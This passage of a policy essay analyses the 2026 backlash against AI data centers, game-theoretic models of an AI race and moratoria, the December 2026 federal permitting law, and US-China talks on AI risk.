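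Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement of this kind. The demands that attract popular support, such as data center moratoria, do not always make good policy, and he expects them to push extinction risk off the agenda. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organize will shape the result.

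There is little evidence that organizing prevents violence. The suspect in the Altman case had been in contact with an organized group and, according to his lawyer, had already been campaigning peacefully. The Indianapolis shooting happened in a dispute over data centers, the part of the backlash with the broadest support and the most success through lawful means. In Festus, Missouri, for example, voters removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion data center. But attacks are too rare for these cases to show whether a larger movement would make them more or less likely.

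A broad movement would probably calm people only if it could deliver what they wanted. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone gets little relief when a data center is blocked, and may become more desperate if the movement's leaders then stop campaigning.

Leaders can at least control their own language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Clips had surfaced in which he called burning down the AI laboratories a "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the remark and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. A larger movement would have more speakers to keep in check, but also more members with a reason to object to such language.

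### Making a restriction adjustable

An expiry date helps officials correct a restriction that turns out to be wrong, because the legislature must decide again instead of letting a halt continue by default. This works badly on its own, though, because the halt then ends regardless of the evidence.

Graded triggers match the strictness of rules to the level of danger. The guidelines that replaced the 1974 halt on gene-splicing experiments required stricter laboratory precautions for riskier ones, and officials relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Carlsmith prefers a similar structure for AI. Developers would have to meet a standard before each new stage, instead of pausing once and then resuming the race unchanged.

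If a restriction states the conditions for lifting it, companies know what they must do before it ends. Those conditions have to be achievable. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus that AI is safe, since waiting has risks too. Bostrom thinks that allowing development once companies meet safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that officials could struggle to write the standards precisely enough.

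Aurora's data center moratorium has an expiry date and a condition for release that the council can meet itself by adopting detailed rules. California's 1976 restriction on nuclear power has no expiry date, and the state can't approve a new plant until the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The federal government has never opened a permanent site for waste from power plants, and the restriction was still in force in 2025. A halt on AI training until developers proved their systems safe could last as long, unless legislators also decided which tests would count as proof, who would judge them, and when the legislature would have to vote again.

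## When governments override resistance to win a race

Even if legislators give a restriction on AI an expiry date and sensible conditions for lifting it, a national government may set it aside for fear of losing to another country. Some critics of the backlash expect this. They argue that public resistance slows AI in one country while a rival carries on, so the first country's government must either let the rival take the lead or override its own citizens. If it overrides them, it will probably discard useful safety checks along with the delays, and the takeoff will be more chaotic than if nobody had protested.

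This argument works only if resistance slows frontier AI enough to affect the race, or leaders at least believe that it does. The rival must also keep going whatever the first country does, and falling behind must be worse than the danger of building too fast. Finally, the government must be able to override resistance and must weaken safety checks when it does.

American politicians already use parts of the argument. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two Republican state representatives in North Carolina, who wrote in April 2026 that data centers blocked there would go to Virginia or overseas, and asked whether residents wanted their data stored in China. A project that moves to Virginia doesn't set the United States back in a race with China, so only their warning about projects going overseas supports a national override. President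 Trump was blunter about the stakes in November, saying "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his abbreviation for "super intelligence"), according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

### The arithmetic of a race

Carlsmith gives a simple example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that you lead. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither country rushes, the risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the value of the surviving world is between that of a world you lead and that of a world the rival leads.

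Carlsmith doesn't assign numbers to these worlds, but doing so makes the logic easier to check. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world you lead 1, a world the rival leads 0.5, and the shared world 0.75. Suppose also that a country that rushes alone always finishes first, and that if both rush, each has an even chance. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to you on average.

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
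|---|---|---|
| You rush | ½ × 0.5 × 1 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| You hold back | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, because you might win and your victory is slightly less likely to kill everyone. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so two rational countries would race even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith compares his example to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, and each settles for a hare if he expects the other to leave.

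This conclusion depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If a shared world is still valued halfway between a world led by you and one led by the rival, holding back remains the best reply to restraint as long as the rival-led world is worth more than about a ninth of the world led by you. Below that, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A politician who describes defeat by China as almost as bad as extinction therefore changes the incentive to rush.

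Whether a country should hold back also depends on how much it trusts its rival. With the values in the table, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint reduced the risk of extinction only to 30%, because nobody used the extra time well, it would need to be about 86% confident. Holding back without strong confidence in the rival therefore makes sense only if a slowdown makes AI much safer.

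If a backlash slows only one country, that country could end up in the worst position, holding back while its rival rushes. A government that expects this has a reason to override its public. But visible public resistance could also help convince the rival that the country will hold back, and each override would make it less convincing. This effect was probably weak in 2026, because Chinese officials had little reason to think that American town councils were restraining frontier research.

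Carlsmith adds that if a second country's rush brings its own danger, restraint can be the best choice even against a rival who rushes. With the values above, if two simultaneous rushes raised the risk of extinction to 80%, joining in would be worth 0.15 and staying out 0.2. But he also notes that a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush whatever others do, and wouldn't want an agreement. Two countries can also end up racing only because each assumes the other will.

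### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) develops a similar idea into a formal model and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses runs no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. The key parameter is C, the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, relative to the value of winning safely. If C is 3, for example, losing control of AI is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

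A state whose rival pauses will also pause if C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1. Here s is the 85% chance that racing goes safely, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival races, the threshold is higher, at sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1. The formulas give these values for two equally capable states.

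| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. More uncertainty makes pausing attractive at a lower C because a state is less sure that cutting corners will win it the race. A smaller prize for the winner has a similar effect.

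The result changes if one state is well ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard has little chance of winning otherwise. This gives some support to the fear that a cautious leader would be overtaken, but only in part of the model's range.

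The model's weak point is C, which Roussel and colleagues treat as an objective cost that both states know, though they acknowledge that leaders act on what they believe. As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, they cite open letters, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has since dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. A leader who believes C is 0.5 will race in every row of the table, however worried scientists and voters are.

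Two other assumptions favour a moratorium. The model assumes that a pause eliminates all risk, whereas Carlsmith leaves a 10% risk even when nobody rushes. It also sets the risk from racing at 15%, a judgment drawn from surveys of researchers. At 5%, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, so states would need to fear a catastrophe more before pausing.

Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single actor, and say that elections can push leaders away from their country's long-term interest. A backlash would enter the model through elections. Voters who blamed their leaders for AI accidents could raise the value of C that an elected president acts on, but anger about electricity bills probably would not, because a president can satisfy those voters and keep racing.

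### Federal steps from July 2025 to November 2026

Trump's first major step to speed up data centers, an order of July 23, 2025, came before most of the backlash. It covered AI projects that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, and projects with at least $500 million in committed spending could also qualify. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Seeks To Streamline Federal Permitting For Data Centers* explains that the order told agencies to offer sites on federal land and military bases, speed up environmental permits and exempt more projects from environmental review. The administration published it alongside an action plan titled "Winning the Race". Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order To Facilitate Data Center Development* warned that many of the order's provisions needed new regulations, which take a long time and invite lawsuits.

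In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Five months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, so Trump was pursuing by order what Congress had just refused to do. The order also called for a federal law to replace state rules, except most of those on data centers. The order had limited effect at first because an executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois both enacted their AI safety laws after he signed it.

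Trump attacked the resistance to data centers more directly in July 2026. A day after Governor Kathy Hochul froze large new data centers in New York, he called the freeze a "terrible decision" and demanded that she reverse it (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Hochul refused within hours. The demand had no legal force, and a president acting alone can do little about a state's control of its own permits.

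On November 20, after voters had backed limits on data centers across the country, Trump threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers abroad. His reason, quoted in Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’*, was that "China will take all of them". He gave no rate or date, and The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that he had not yet told his officials.

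Trump may not have the power to impose a "tremendous tax" on US tech firms. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that a main emergency-powers law does not let a president impose tariffs. Tariffs also normally apply to imported goods, which would not include a data center in Finland.

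If he did find a way, the tax would close one of the main routes around local opposition. Companies would need American sites more, which would give the towns that control them more bargaining power. Trump encouraged towns to use it. "They have plenty of money. Take it," he said of the technology companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). He wanted residents to charge a high price for data centers but not to refuse them.

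### What the December 2026 law takes and gives

Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), the electricity and permitting bill that the Senate had advanced in early November, on December 3, 2026. The final Senate vote was 63 to 32, closer than the November vote. Fourteen Democrats voted for the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

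Much of the law concerns the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before approving a project. Opponents of pipelines, mines and power lines have often sued under it, arguing that an agency's study was inadequate. They must now sue within 150 days after the approval becomes public, according to Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026). The usual limit had been six years, as KUNM's *Environmental review bill would sharply restrict public challenges to federal projects* (2025) explained when an earlier bill proposed the same cut.

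Fewer people can sue, because a challenger must allege direct harm and must have commented on the project during the agency's review. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* explains that, under the text introduced in September, a comment on a full environmental impact statement would ordinarily have to be detailed enough to alert the agency to the issue later raised in court. Residents who learn of a project after the comment period may therefore be unable to sue. Challenges also go directly to a federal appeals court.

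Courts can now do less even when objectors win. Judges who found that an agency had ignored a data center's effect on a river could previously cancel the approval or stop construction. Now they must generally send the environmental study back to the agency and leave the approval in force, so construction can continue while officials correct the study and might finish before they do. Judges can still order a preliminary halt for violations of other federal laws, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026).

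In return, objectors got protection from higher bills. Utilities can't pass the extra cost of serving a new data center on to other customers, and the center's owner must provide money or guarantees before a utility builds the necessary equipment. AI companies had already promised the administration in March to pay for new power supplies whether or not they used the electricity (Tiber Creek Group, *Spotlight BYOG*, 2026), and the law turns that promise into an obligation.

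Estimates of the bill's benefits come mostly from its supporters. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) cites figures from a statement by Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who helped write the bill. Data centers would pay about $55 billion for transmission lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Households would save between $50 and $78 a year by 2040. According to AP, Trump promised savings of at least $400 a year, several times Heinrich's estimate.

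Supporters also overstated how many data centers the protection covers. WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* quotes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, another Democratic author of the bill, saying that "current and future data centers" would have to pay for grid upgrades. But Sheppard says the household protections apply only to sites that connect to the grid on or after December 3, 2026. Changes to federal transmission charges might affect older sites, but people whose bills have already risen because of existing data centers get less than Whitehouse suggested.

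State governments may have gained the most useful powers. They can put data centers in a separate class of electricity customers, with higher rates and a later place in the queue for grid connections. They can also require a data center to secure new generating capacity or limit how much power it draws. A state that wanted to slow construction could slow it considerably with these powers, even if its stated aim was to protect the grid.

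### Override or bargain

The permitting law is both an override and a bargain, because it makes it harder for objectors to stop a project in federal court but better protects them from paying for it. The Trump administration tried to override environmental objections with its July 2025 order, which offered objectors nothing, and state legislatures with its December 2025 order. Its attack on New York and its threatened tax were mostly pressure, though Trump also urged residents to bargain when he threatened the tax.

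Many local objectors did not get what they wanted from the bargain, because they had asked for the power to refuse data centers as well as lower bills. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon offered an amendment to ban data centers on public land, where companies had proposed at least 17 campuses across six western states. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* that the senators managing the bill kept his amendment off the list of those to be voted on. Groetzinger's organization, the Center for Western Priorities, opposed the law.

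The law's supporters in Congress defended it by citing the AI race. Senator Alan Armstrong, a former pipeline executive, warned that the country's leadership in AI would go "right out the door" if the bill failed. Most Democrats voted against it, and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that some wanted to wait for their new majorities in January and negotiate a better deal. The sponsors passed it in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress, and the next one would probably have asked for more.

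But the backlash probably did not cause the override. Lawmakers had negotiated over permitting for years, and Trump's first order came months before the revolt of 2026. His administration would likely have removed obstacles to data centers without the protests. The backlash mainly influenced the terms of the override. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) notes that many Democrats had just won elections by promising to protect households from the cost of data centers.

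None of these steps has stopped the resistance. Organized opposition more than doubled in early 2026, months after the July 2025 order. By November 20, voters had favoured limits on data centers in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by IBTimes UK. Foley & Lardner's summary of the new law lists nothing that would strike down a town's zoning rules or moratorium. A data center on private land that needs no federal permit usually avoids NEPA review anyway, so most local opponents were never relying on NEPA.

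Closing federal courts to opponents could still push more of them towards ballots, zoning boards and state utility commissions. Ballot measures had already multiplied before the law existed, so their growth is not evidence of this effect. Developers can still sue towns in state court. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that several places repealed or replaced their moratoria after legal challenges.

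How much AI oversight an override removes depends on the override. A NEPA study covers water, wildlife and noise, and gives no one the power to check how a company trains its models. Weakening NEPA therefore removes a source of delay and some environmental protection, but almost no oversight of frontier AI. The December 2025 order is more worrying for safety, though it got less public attention than data centers did. The state laws it targets include some of the few American rules that apply directly to the companies building the most capable systems. Removing those laws would save the companies little time and leave outsiders knowing less about their work.

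Under the permitting law, agencies generally can't revoke a private project's federal permits once it holds all of them. This would make it harder for a future president to slow AI by withdrawing a data center's permits. But Sheppard lists broad exceptions, including urgent harms and actions under "any applicable law or regulation", so a new statute on AI safety could probably still restrict what happens inside a data center.

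### Talks with China and the Shenzhen summit

All these steps make more sense if China will race regardless, but its government has been willing to discuss the dangers of AI. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September, and their agreements included better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

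Talks alone don't show that either country would slow down. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma also negotiate, because both would gain from an agreement that someone could enforce. In a stag hunt, reliable information about what the other side is doing may be enough without enforcement, because neither wants to rush if the other is holding back. Regular communication would therefore be more valuable if Carlsmith is right about the game, and it might also reveal whether he is.

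Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The leaders announced no training limits or inspections and set no date for an agreement on either.

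The American position was less clear. The White House had not released an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* assessed the meeting. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), an AP report, says that Trump promised at the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The next day, back in Washington, he threatened the tax on overseas data centers. Shenzhen therefore added a restatement of goodwill, mostly from the Chinese side, to the earlier agreements.

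Washington had also issued new controls on renting American chips to Chinese companies three days before the summit. Beijing objected and threatened countermeasures. If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause but gives the laggard more reason to race. But Trump has presented the controls as a way to win the race, so Chinese leaders have little reason to expect him to use the lead to pause.
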